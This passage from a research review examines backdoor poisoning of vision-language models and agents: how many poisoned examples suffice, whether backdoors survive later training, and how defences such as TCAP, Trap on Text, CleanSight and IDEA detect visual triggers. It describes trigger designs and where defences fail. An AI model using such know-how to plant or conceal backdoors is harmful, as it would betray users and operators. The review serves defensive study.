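An older, similar experiment with images used much smaller models. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP-type models, in which an image encoder and a text encoder learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. These models don't write text, but many VLMs, including LLaVA, take their vision encoder from one. They added a small patch to some of the training pictures and gave those pictures captions that described something else. With 300 poisoned pictures among 3 million (0.01%), the patch produced the attacker's label about half the time.

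Carlini and Terzis then varied the amount of clean data. To avoid training thousands of models, they replaced the ASR with a score for how much the patch makes unrelated pictures look alike to the encoder:

$$z = \frac{\bar s_{\text{trig}}-\bar s_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $\bar s$ is the mean similarity between the vectors of two random pictures, with or without the patch, and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ is the standard deviation of that similarity for clean pictures. The printed formula divides by the variance, but the reported scores fit the standard deviation. In one test, the patch raised the mean similarity from about 0.1 to 0.78, giving a score of about 5.

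With 300 poisoned pictures, the score stayed about the same whether the training set held 50,000 pictures or 3 million. With 75, it was steady up to one million pictures, then fell at two and three million. The formula for $S$ gives this pattern if, to use invented values, $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the attack needs a strength of 40. The 75 pictures have a strength of 47 in a set of one million but only 32 in a set of two million, while the 300 still have a strength of 95 in a set of three million. The number of poisoned pictures an attack needs can therefore look constant over one range of dataset sizes but not over a wider one.

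The difference matters for the collections developers now train on. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* puts one of them, LAION-5B, at 5.85 billion image-text pairs. An attacker would need to place only 300 pictures among those pairs if that number were enough at any scale, but 585,000 if the attack needed a 0.01% share. We can't tell which is closer to the truth from an experiment that stopped at 3 million pairs.

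Among three models that are all tiny by current standards, the larger ones were easier to poison. The model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, the one with 5 million learned it in only some training runs, and the one with 30 million learned it every time.

Patch position may be one reason why *BackdoorVLM*'s randomly placed patch failed at a 1% poisoning rate while Zhang, Yang and colleagues' fixed one worked. Carlini and Terzis found that with 75 poisoned pictures, a fixed patch scored 2.5 and a randomly placed one scored almost zero. With more than about 300, random placement gave the stronger backdoor. In the BadSem experiments, however, fixing the position gave no advantage.

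There is much less evidence on scale for VLMs. *BackdoorVLM* raised the number of poisoned examples from 200 to 1,000 but kept the same 20,000 clean ones, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, and either could explain why the patch worked better. A better test would keep the 1,000 poisoned examples and increase the clean ones to 100,000. If the patch still worked, that would show that the number matters rather than the share. In the largest relevant experiment, Liang, Liang and colleagues tested MABA on 350,000 examples and showed that a large, varied training set doesn't prevent a visual backdoor, but they did not repeat the test with less clean data.

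Researchers have studied model size a little more. *VisualTrap* and the patch from Zhang, Yang and colleagues each worked about equally well on every model size tested, up to 32 billion parameters for the patch. Size alone evidently gives no protection within this range, but the success rates are too high for us to tell whether larger models need fewer poisoned examples.

### Why the counts do not form a scaling law

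A small number of poisoned examples can also be a large share of the training data. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned text-only agents to carry out an attacker's command while using an operating system, browsing the web or shopping online. They used at most 500 backdoor examples, compared with 1,000 in *BackdoorVLM*, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data. The ASR was at least 85% for all three agents.

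When Wang and colleagues lowered the share on one agent, the result depended on the task and the fine-tuning method. At 20%, one method still gave an ASR above 90% for web browsing but only 35% for the operating system. The other method did well even at low shares. (The scores for the operating system move in steps of five points, which suggests only about 20 test cases.)

The table sets some of these attacks side by side.

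| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Carlini and Terzis | 300 pictures | 0.01% | Attacker's label about 50% of the time |
| MABA, larger test | 700 | 0.2% | 97% ASR |
| *BackdoorVLM*, trigger word | About 200 | 1% | Refusals 100% of the time |
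| *BackdoorVLM*, small patch | About 200 | 1% | Refusals 0–5% of the time |
| *BadAgent* | Up to 500 | 50% | At least 85% ASR |

A few hundred poisoned examples are not enough for every attack. The two *BackdoorVLM* rows have the same models, data and number of poisoned examples, yet one attack works and the other fails. A scaling law predicts how one quantity changes as another grows, and researchers establish it by varying one factor while holding the rest fixed. Between most rows of this table, the trigger, target behaviour, model and training all change at once, so comparing those rows can't establish a scaling law.

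Poisoned examples also differ in size. A poisoned document in the text study contained about 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens, whereas a poisoned VLM example may be one picture with a one-sentence refusal. The number of passes over the data varies too. *BackdoorVLM* made two passes over its 200 examples, or 400 exposures to the trigger, while Carlini and Terzis made 30 passes over their 300 pictures, or 9,000 exposures. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which tested a defence on the same collection of captioned pictures, poisoned 1,500 of them and made 64 passes, or 96,000 exposures.

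Most papers also report a number of poisoned examples that worked, without looking for the smallest number that would. Souly and colleagues did narrow the minimum to between 100 and 250 documents. For *BackdoorVLM*'s patch on LLaVA, the minimum is between 200 and 1,000 examples. Pooling results from other papers wouldn't narrow that range much, because 14 of the 16 papers in *Meta-Research on Backdoors* used their own datasets, and only a quarter justified their assumptions about what the attacker can do.

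Someone attacking an agent may want several triggers that cause different actions, like the app icons of Luo and colleagues. The number of examples that is enough for one conspicuous patch and one fixed sentence is therefore a poor guide to how many such an attack would need.

### Ordinary training after the attack

An attacker who poisons an early stage of training, or publishes a backdoored model for others to adapt, has no control over later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) followed a backdoor through two later training stages in text-only coding agents. The trigger was a code comment, and the target behaviour was a command that leaks a credentials file.

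They then trained the agent further, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. They first fine-tuned it on successful examples of ordinary programming work, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for solving programming tasks. The table gives the ASRs in per cent. Its last column is for models that the attacker had prepared to withstand later training.

| Model size | Before later training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared model, after both |
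|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. There is no clear trend with model size. Even an attack success rate (ASR) of 8% can be a risk, because an agent can meet the same trigger many times. If each encounter were independent, ten would give a 57% chance of at least one leak.

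Zhan and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor, but their evidence for this is weak. Each ASR comes from 100 test cases, so the rise from 7% to 8% on the largest model is a difference of one case. When they placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, that model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, which could also be chance, and they say they haven't established whether the increases are reproducible. Reinforcement learning also lasted only 150 steps, compared with 3,000 updates of fine-tuning. The two kinds of step are not equivalent, but a longer run might have changed more.

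A larger problem is that the backdoor badly damaged the largest agent. The clean version solved 101 of 300 test tasks, while the backdoored version solved 20 before the developer trained it further and 14 after both stages of that training. A developer would probably have rejected such a model, whatever its origin. The later training also made this agent worse at the work it was supposed to learn, so it is doubtful that this training represents the kind used for a successful product.

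Other results on text differ on how much clean training weakens a backdoor. Wang and colleagues describe their agent backdoors as extremely robust to fine-tuning on trustworthy data. Souly and colleagues found that the language-switching backdoor slowly faded as they continued training on clean text. The speed varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, but they compared only three cases and drew no conclusion about the cause. In the formula above, $\varepsilon$ depends on how much the weight changes required by the new task disturb the weights that hold the backdoor, so it isn't fixed for a given model.

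The nearest comparison for visual triggers is *VisualTrap*, whose backdoor largely survived clean fine-tuning when it was in the vision part of the model. It lasted better than the text backdoors of Zhan and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in nearly everything else, including the amount of later training. *VisualTrap* did not follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

A backdoor in the vision encoder might survive later training because developers often freeze the encoder. Its response to the trigger then stays the same, and training can only change how the projector and language model respond to its output. If developers train the encoder too, the backdoor loses that protection. Repeating the same clean fine-tuning with the encoder frozen and unfrozen would show how much this matters.

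### When a second backdoor interferes with the first

Later training does not always either erase or preserve a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a text-only agent with 8 billion parameters, then trained it on a second backdoor with a different trigger and action. The second backdoor represents a defense in which someone who doesn't know the original trigger installs a known backdoor, hoping to displace the hidden one, and then trains the model to ignore the known trigger.

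Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor had four outcomes for the first:

- Erasure, in about 56% of cases: the original trigger no longer had any notable effect.
- Rerouting, in 19%: the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action.
- Persistence, in 15%: the original trigger still set off the original action.
- Partial survival, in 10%: a weakened form of the original behaviour remained.

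The paper gives the last three figures without units, but they are presumably percentages, since they add up to the 44% of backdoors that were not erased. Huang and colleagues classify a backdoor as persistent if its ASR is above 15%, so this group can include backdoors that later training had greatly weakened.

Rerouting can make a low ASR misleading. A tester who checks only for the original action would conclude that the backdoor was gone, even though the trigger still made the agent do something the user had not asked for. In these experiments, the training examples also taught the agent to announce that it had noticed the trigger, so Huang and colleagues could measure recognition separately from action. Some models still announced the known trigger every time after they had learned to refuse the action that went with it.

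When both triggers were of the same kind, such as two place names or two languages, the original backdoor was always either erased or rerouted. Huang and colleagues think this is because triggers of one kind shared the same announcement, so the second backdoor overwrote the action attached to that announcement. If so, the result may partly depend on how they wrote the training examples. Two app icons might interfere similarly, but these experiments included no images.

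The second step, in which the model learns to ignore the known trigger, removed most of the remaining backdoors. The original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When a model contained two to four hidden backdoors from the start, the backdoor added later erased only about 36% of them, so several backdoors planted together seem harder to remove than one.

None of this is ordinary fine-tuning, so the 56% doesn't measure the chance that a developer's normal training would remove a backdoor. All 115 experiments also used the same base model and benchmark.

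### Evidence from real supply chains

These experiments assume that one organisation adapts a model trained by another, which is common practice. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the company Cursor built from the open model Kimi K2.5 with further pretraining, a short period of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 takes images as well as text, so developers can adapt multimodal models in the same way. Nothing suggests that either model contains a backdoor.

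Evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack is much harder to find. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026. He separates controlled demonstrations, in which researchers plant the backdoor themselves, from confirmed incidents outside the laboratory. He found real cases of some parts of an attack, such as agents that crossed their boundaries or published software packages on their own. He found no public case of the complete sequence, in which a dormant behaviour spreads with a widely used system, a trigger later activates it, and the agents use their access to cause large-scale destruction.

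That finding is narrow, because the sequence is demanding and someone could distribute a backdoored model without completing it. Matsuoka also counts dormant instructions in an agent's memory or plug-ins, which are not backdoors in the sense of trained behaviour. His review covers language-model agents in general and did not set out to examine published VLMs, GUI agents or robot models for visual triggers, so it leaves open whether a backdoored multimodal model is in circulation. In *BackdoorVLM*, *VisualTrap*, *AttackVLA* and similar work, researchers built the backdoored models themselves.

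The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a backdoor is meant to stay hidden until its trigger appears. Matsuoka notes that a trigger can depend on a particular tool, a retrieved document or events over several turns of a conversation. Testing a model in a chat window would miss such triggers. A trigger that depends on an object in a room or an icon on a screen would be just as easy to miss in text-only tests.

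### Closed frontier models

Researchers have backdoored closed models only through the services that let customers fine-tune them. Souly and colleagues did this with OpenAI's text model GPT-3.5-turbo and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. The *BEAT* experiments on GPT-4o, which used images, only partly succeeded, and the backdoor sometimes activated without its trigger.

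These results show that a customer whose fine-tuning data contains poisoned examples can get a backdoored version of a closed model. They are weak evidence about the model everyone else uses, which the developer trained on its own data with its own checks. Both models tested are also several generations old.

Outsiders can't run the most informative tests on current closed models. They don't have the training data, so they can't search for poisoned examples or count them. They also can't look inside the vision encoder. If a closed model behaved oddly when a certain icon appeared, they would have no unpoisoned copy to test with the same screenshot, so they couldn't easily tell a backdoor from an ordinary mistake.

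## Which defences still work when the trigger is visual?

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have it, and has to examine the model or check each input before acting on the output. Researchers built most of the older methods for text-only models or image classifiers, and few of them work against visual triggers in VLMs. Some newer methods, which measure the model's attention or its response to a changed instruction, have done much better in tests.

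### Why older defences don't carry over

A text filter removes words that look out of place. In the prompt "Describe the photo cf", a language model gives "cf" a very low probability, so the filter deletes it, which disables the trigger. When the trigger is in the image, the prompt contains no odd word to delete.

Trigger reconstruction examines the model instead of the prompt. The defender searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give the same output every time, because a backdoor provides exactly that kind of shortcut. For an image classifier $f$ and a possible label $c$, the search looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\tau$ that minimise

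$$\sum_{I} L\big(f((1-m)\odot I+m\odot\tau),\,c\big)+\mu\,\|m\|_1$$

The sum runs over clean images, $L$ is small when the classifier outputs $c$, and the last term, with weight $\mu$, penalises large masks. The defender repeats the search for every label. If the mask for one label is far smaller than the others, that label is probably the attacker's target.

Trigger reconstruction runs a separate search for each possible target output, so a classifier with ten labels needs ten searches. A VLM with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about $3\times10^{22}$ possible five-token answers. A GUI agent on a display of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels can click on 2.6 million points and type any text. In VisualTrap, the agent clicks on the trigger itself, so there is no fixed output to search for. Luo and colleagues point out that reconstruction assumes a known, limited set of targets and can become unreliable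 when the output is an open-ended series of actions.

A visual trigger is also harder to search for. A one-token text trigger must be in the vocabulary, so a defender could in principle try all 32,000 tokens. A 20×20-pixel patch has 1,200 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{2890}$ patterns. The defender doesn't have to try them all, because they can adjust the pixels gradually towards a pattern that works. But this method also finds adversarial perturbations, which work on clean models, so a successful pattern doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

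It is still unclear whether recent scanners for backdoored language models can find visual triggers in VLMs. The comparisons by Luo and colleagues, by Zhang and colleagues and in *IDEA* don't include any of these scanners.

Run-time detectors made for image classifiers have also done badly on GUI agents. *IDEA* adapted several that alter the screenshot or measure the model's confidence. When set to flag 1% of clean inputs, each caught less than 10% of triggered steps for every one of the five triggers in the main comparison. STRIP, an older method tested separately, caught 94% of steps with a fixed patch but at most 17% with any other trigger.

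### Eight defences against notification icons

Luo and colleagues say that AgentRAE, their attack with app icons in notifications, circumvents eight defences, but they tested only three. They ruled out the other five because these don't suit the problem, which doesn't show that the attack defeats them. Neural Cleanse, MOTH, ABS and MMBD need a fixed list of targets, and MNTD typically trains thousands of extra models to learn how clean and backdoored ones differ. They estimate that fine-tuning a model with seven billion parameters once takes about two hours on an A800 graphics processor, so 1,000 runs would take about 2,000 hours.

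The other three change the model's weights. Fine-tuning continues training on clean data. Fine-pruning first removes units that stay inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may depend on them. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the backdoored model to match the copy's internal attention. The results are for the Random split of GUIOdyssey, in per cent:

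| Defence | Clean steps right | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 90.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 70.0 | 88.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.9 | 86.4 |
| Neural attention distillation | 73.4 | 89.2 |

Before the attack, the agent got 74.9% of clean steps right. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy but lowered the attack success rate by less than four percentage points, so a recovery in accuracy doesn't mean the backdoor is gone.

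Luo and colleagues did not isolate the reason for these failures. Perhaps the clean data rarely or never paired the trigger icons with correct actions, so little or nothing in it contradicted what the model had learned. Training on such pairs might remove the backdoor, but the defender would need to know which icons to include. Luo and colleagues discuss this idea and a simpler one, masking the notification area, which would hide the trigger but prevent the agent from doing tasks that depend on notifications.

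### Filtering the fine-tuning data

Companies that fine-tune models on customers' data can look for poisoned examples before they release the result. BYE (short for "Believe Your Eyes"), the method in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025), does this without any clean reference data. The company first fine-tunes the model on the whole dataset, including any poisoned examples. It then runs the model on the same examples and records the attention $a_i$ that each image token receives in each layer. The entropy

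$$H=-\sum_i a_i\log a_i$$

is high when attention is spread over many tokens and low when a few tokens receive nearly all of it. A patch trigger tends to draw attention onto itself, so BYE treats examples with abnormally low entropy as poisoned and removes them. The company can then train a new model on the rest.

Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, explain why this filter misses triggers that cover the whole picture. Suppose the image tokens together receive half of the model's attention. If that attention falls evenly on nine tokens around a patch, the entropy is $0.5\ln(9/0.5)$, or about 1.4. It rises to about 2.6 for an ordinary object covering 100 tokens, and to 3.5 for a pattern spread over all 576. A blended trigger can therefore have higher entropy than a clean picture, so a filter that removes low-entropy examples would keep it. Liu and colleagues also found that BYE performed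 worse on recent models.

The TCAP defence compares the attention to three parts of the input: the system instructions (fixed text the developer places before the conversation), the image and the user's question. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which calculate attention separately. In a few heads, a trigger moves attention away from the system instructions and towards the part of the input that contains the trigger. In some others, it does the opposite. Neither change depends on the trigger's shape or on whether the trigger is in the image or the text.

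TCAP uses the share of attention on the system instructions as its measure, because an attacker who alters images and questions leaves those instructions unchanged. For each head, it fits a mixture of one to five bell curves to the shares across all training examples. It then separates a small group, possibly the poisoned examples, from the main group, and scores how little their distributions $p_t$ and $p_b$ overlap:

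$$\text{separation}=\frac{1}{\int \min\big(p_t(s),\,p_b(s)\big)\,ds}$$

Suppose about 60% of a head's attention goes to the system instructions in most examples, but in 1% of examples only about 30% does. The two distributions hardly overlap, so the head gets a high score. A vote among the highest-scoring heads then determines which examples to remove. Liu and colleagues report consistently strong results across models and types of attack.

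The poisoned group is harder to find at low poisoning rates because it has few members. Filtering also doesn't protect someone who receives a finished model from the attacker, as in the AgentRAE scenario.

### Replacing the user's question

If a visual trigger always produces the same refusal, the response no longer depends on the user's question. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) based a run-time test on this in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*. When they fine-tuned LLaVA with a patch trigger, the model attended more to the image when answering triggered inputs than clean ones, and its answers depended less on the wording of the question.

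Their method, Trap on Text, runs the model on the same picture twice, once with the real question and once with every token of the question replaced by a random one. It first checks whether the two answers, $a$ and $\tilde a$, share a phrase. If they do, it compares the model's confidence in them:

$$\text{drift}=|H(a)-H(\tilde a)|$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's token predictions, averaged over the answer, and is higher when the model is less certain. For a photograph of two cats and the question "How many cats are there?", a clean model might answer "Two cats". If gibberish replaced the question, it would probably give a different answer with less confidence. A backdoored model whose input contains its trigger gives the same refusal in both cases, with about the same confidence. Trap on Text classifies the input as triggered if the answers share a phrase and the drift is below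 a set threshold.

Rong and colleagues tested Trap on Text with LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, using two sets of questions and both patch and blended triggers. At a 10% poisoning rate, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from between 91% and 100% to at most 0.3%, and accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. In the same tests, three methods that try to clean the image left the ASR between 69% and 99.9%. At a 1% poisoning rate, Trap on Text left an ASR of 4.8% for the patch and 1.7% for the blended pattern.

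Trap on Text was also tested against two attacks designed to get past it. It lowered the first attack's success rate from about 98% to 4% with a patch trigger, and from 99% to 5% with a blended pattern. The second attack's success rates fell to 4.5% and 0.7%, but they were only 32% and 22% before the defence, so this is weaker evidence that the defence works.

The method doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs the output token probabilities, which a commercial service may not reveal. The main tests also favour it, because the target was always a fixed refusal and the correct answers depended on the question. With a prompt such as "Describe the image", a clean model might describe the picture even after receiving gibberish, which could cause more false alarms.

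### Correcting attention while the model runs

A defence that only detects a trigger leaves the user without an answer. Zhang and colleagues propose CleanSight, which tries to remove the trigger's influence so that the model can answer normally. In the middle layers of a VLM, text usually receives much more attention than the image. They found that a visual trigger reverses this, and that the image tokens with the most attention coincide with the trigger patch. They call this "attention stealing".

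To test whether the shift in attention causes the target behaviour, they moved the attention on image tokens step by step towards its average, $\bar a$:

$$a_i'=(1-\eta)\,a_i+\eta\,\bar a$$

The attack success rate (ASR) dropped quickly as $\eta$ increased. At $\eta=1$, every image token received equal attention and the backdoor stopped working, although the trigger was still in the image. Altering the pixels barely lowered the ASR on LLaVA.

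CleanSight works in three steps:

1. For every head in three middle layers, it divides the attention on the image by the attention on the user's prompt.
2. It compares these ratios with their means and standard deviations on 200 clean examples. If a head's ratio is normally 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a ratio of 1.1 is six standard deviations too high. The method squares the deviations of all heads, adds them and takes the square root. It flags an input whose result exceeds the 99th percentile of the clean examples.
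3. For a flagged input, it finds the image tokens whose attention exceeds a limit in any head, and blocks attention to them in all later layers.

The table gives the ASR in per cent on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images, when half of the fine-tuning examples are poisoned. ZIP blurs the image and then uses an image generator to restore its content.

| Defence | Patch | Blended pattern | Slight warping | TrojVLM |
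|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blurring | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Mirroring, shrinking and rotating | 82.8 | 97.7 | 92.6 | 89.8 |
| ZIP | 80.5 | 84.8 | 7.0 | 85.9 |
| CleanSight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |

Among the defences that clean the image, only ZIP worked well, and only against warping. CleanSight kept the attack success rate at or below 4.7% across six attacks and four datasets. TrojVLM was the hardest attack to stop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it shifts attention only mildly because its training preserves the meaning of the normal answer. This fits the earlier TrojVLM example in which the patch did not dominate the model's processing.

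CleanSight also worked at lower poisoning rates and on other models. With 1% of examples poisoned, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of at most 2.7% after the defence. On four sizes of Qwen3-VL, the ASR after the defence was zero for all three triggers tested.

Zhang and colleagues describe clean performance as almost unchanged, which is true of most of their tests, but with the VLOOD attack the clean score fell from 66.5 to 53.3 on one set of questions and from 104.2 to 85.9 on one set of captions. False alarms may explain part of the drop. The false alarm rate was 2% to 5% in the half-poisoned tests where they measured it, although a 99th-percentile threshold should give about 1%. CleanSight calculates the means and the threshold from the same 200 examples, which probably makes the threshold too low for new examples.

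The pruning may also remove more than the trigger. The default limit is 0.0001 of a head's attention, and LLaVA has 576 image tokens, so the average image token is over the limit if the whole picture receives more than 6% of the attention. When Zhang and colleagues pruned every input without first checking for a trigger, the clean score fell by 9 to 14 points. They think the loss isn't larger because earlier layers have already passed on most of the picture's content. Removing 90% of the image tokens at random left the ASR at almost 100%, so it matters which tokens the method blocks.

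Zhang and colleagues also tested CleanSight against attackers who knew how it detects and prunes, and who trained their backdoors to avoid it. With CleanSight applied, the ASR was still zero in seven of nine tests, and 4.2% and 7.4% in the other two. Training to avoid CleanSight also weakened some attacks, one of which worked only 53% of the time even without the defence. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't hide the shift in attention without destroying the backdoor. The nine tests support this, but they cover only one model and can't rule out a better attack.

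These tests cover only backdoors that make the model produce a fixed sentence, and they assume that the attacker can change only the projector or small added matrices. The defender can compare the rest of an open model with the official release. If the original model's publisher planted the backdoor, or if the backdoor is in the vision encoder, as in one version of VisualTrap, the defender may be unable to make that comparison, or the model's attention may behave differently.

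### Auditing each action of a GUI agent

*IDEA* changes the input and measures how the agent's decision responds. It doesn't rely on the agent's own attention, which may be misleading if the agent is compromised. Normally, the user's instruction determines where the agent clicks. When a backdoor activates, the instruction loses influence, or a part of the screen that the instruction didn't mention gains influence.

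Before the agent acts, *IDEA* takes the vector from which the model produces the first token of its action. It then runs two tests.

The first changes the instruction. If the user asked the agent to open the cart, the method substitutes up to four other instructions, such as "Click on the 'Settings' element", each naming something visible on the screen. It ignores substitutes that the agent doesn't treat as real instructions, and takes the median distance the vector moves for the rest. A new instruction should move the vector a long way on a clean screen, but may hardly move it if a trigger controls the action.

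The second removes a region of the screen. The method selects up to four regions using the operating system's list of screen elements, text recognition and a map of what influenced the decision. It replaces each region's image tokens in turn with tokens from a blurred screenshot, and records the largest change in the decision. Removing a region that contains the trigger should change the decision sharply.

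Unusual but clean screens can also produce large movements. *IDEA* therefore compares each result with clean steps whose vectors are equally far from the average. Let $u$ be how much stronger the effect of removing a region is than expected, and $v$ how much weaker the effect of changing the instruction is, both in standard deviations. The score is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\max(u,0)^2+\max(v,0)^2}$$

Either sign of a trigger can raise the score, and a normal result on one test can't cancel an abnormal result on the other. In an example where the agent clicked on a small icon, $u$ was 1.35 and $v$ was 3.63, giving a score of 3.87.

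To save time, the method runs these tests only if the original vector is unusually far from the clean average. This happens in about 5% of clean steps and at least 98% of triggered ones. With the whole procedure, a clean step takes about 10% longer.

### How clean steps set the false alarm rate

The defender sets the alarm threshold using clean steps that were not used to build the score. With $n$ such steps and a target false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of their scores.

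With 299 clean steps and a 1% false-alarm target, the threshold is the third-highest score. If a new clean step comes from the same mix of screens, it is equally likely to take any of the 300 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top three places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $3/300$, or 1%. The defender can set this threshold without any examples of an attack.

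The 1% is an average over possible sets of clean steps. Across 20 random splits of the data, the false alarm rate averaged 0.6% to 0.8% but reached 2.3% in the worst split. The guarantee also applies to each step separately, so the chance of a false alarm is higher over a whole task. It no longer holds if the agent encounters a different mix of screens, though six mild changes, such as heavy compression and inverted colours, did not raise the false alarm rate.

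### Results for five triggers

*IDEA* tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using recorded phone tasks and poisoning 10% of the training steps. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that each method detected at a 1% target. The simple check uses only the vector's distance from the clean average.

| Trigger and target action | Simple check | *IDEA* |
|---|---|---|
| Icon in a fixed corner, click on a fixed point | 99.9 | 100 |
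| Banner, click on the banner | 99.9 | 100 |
| Icon in a fixed corner, type the attacker's text | 100 | 99.9 |
| Icon in a random place, click on the icon | 53.2 | 96.2 |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | 89.1 | 89.8 |

The simple check is enough for the first three triggers. *IDEA* helps most when the agent clicks on an icon in a random place, as in VisualTrap. The vector stays close to normal during these clicks, but changing the instruction moves it much less than it should.

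The faint pattern is the hardest case. It has no single region to remove, and the agent still responds to changed instructions, so the instruction has a weaker effect in only 19% of these steps. Most detections come from the other test, because blurring even one region disturbs the decision more than it does on a clean screen. *IDEA* claims no advantage over the simple check here. With a stricter false alarm target of 0.5%, *IDEA* detected 57% of these attacks and the simple check detected 71%.

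Using another model to judge the agent's actions was much less effective. In a separate test, a VLM judge caught 48% of the banner attacks and at most 3% of the others. *IDEA* also cites a result from AdapAction, an attack whose target action depends on the interface. A defence based on a language model caught 38% of those attacks but flagged 28% of clean steps.

The researchers finalised the score's formula after seeing results for these five triggers, so they tested it on two backdoored models they had kept out of development. It detected 97.5% of attacks with a new full-screen pattern on the 3B model, and 88.3% of those with the randomly placed icon on OS-Atlas-Base-7B. False alarm rates were below 1% in both tests. On each model a simpler score did better, but no simpler score did well on both.

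An alarm shows that something has taken control of the decision, but it may not be a backdoor, since a prompt injection that misleads a clean agent could also set off the alarm. The defender also needs the model's weights and about 400 clean steps for calibration. With only 200 steps, detection of the faint pattern fell to 72%.

*IDEA* tested all five triggers only on the 3B model. On three 7B agents, it tested the icon in the fixed corner and detected 92% to 100% of attacks. Those tests separated training and test data less strictly, and their false alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.3% exceeded the 1% target. The faint pattern was meant to defeat the assumption that a trigger occupies one region, but *IDEA* did not test an attacker who knows the detection score and does not claim to withstand one.
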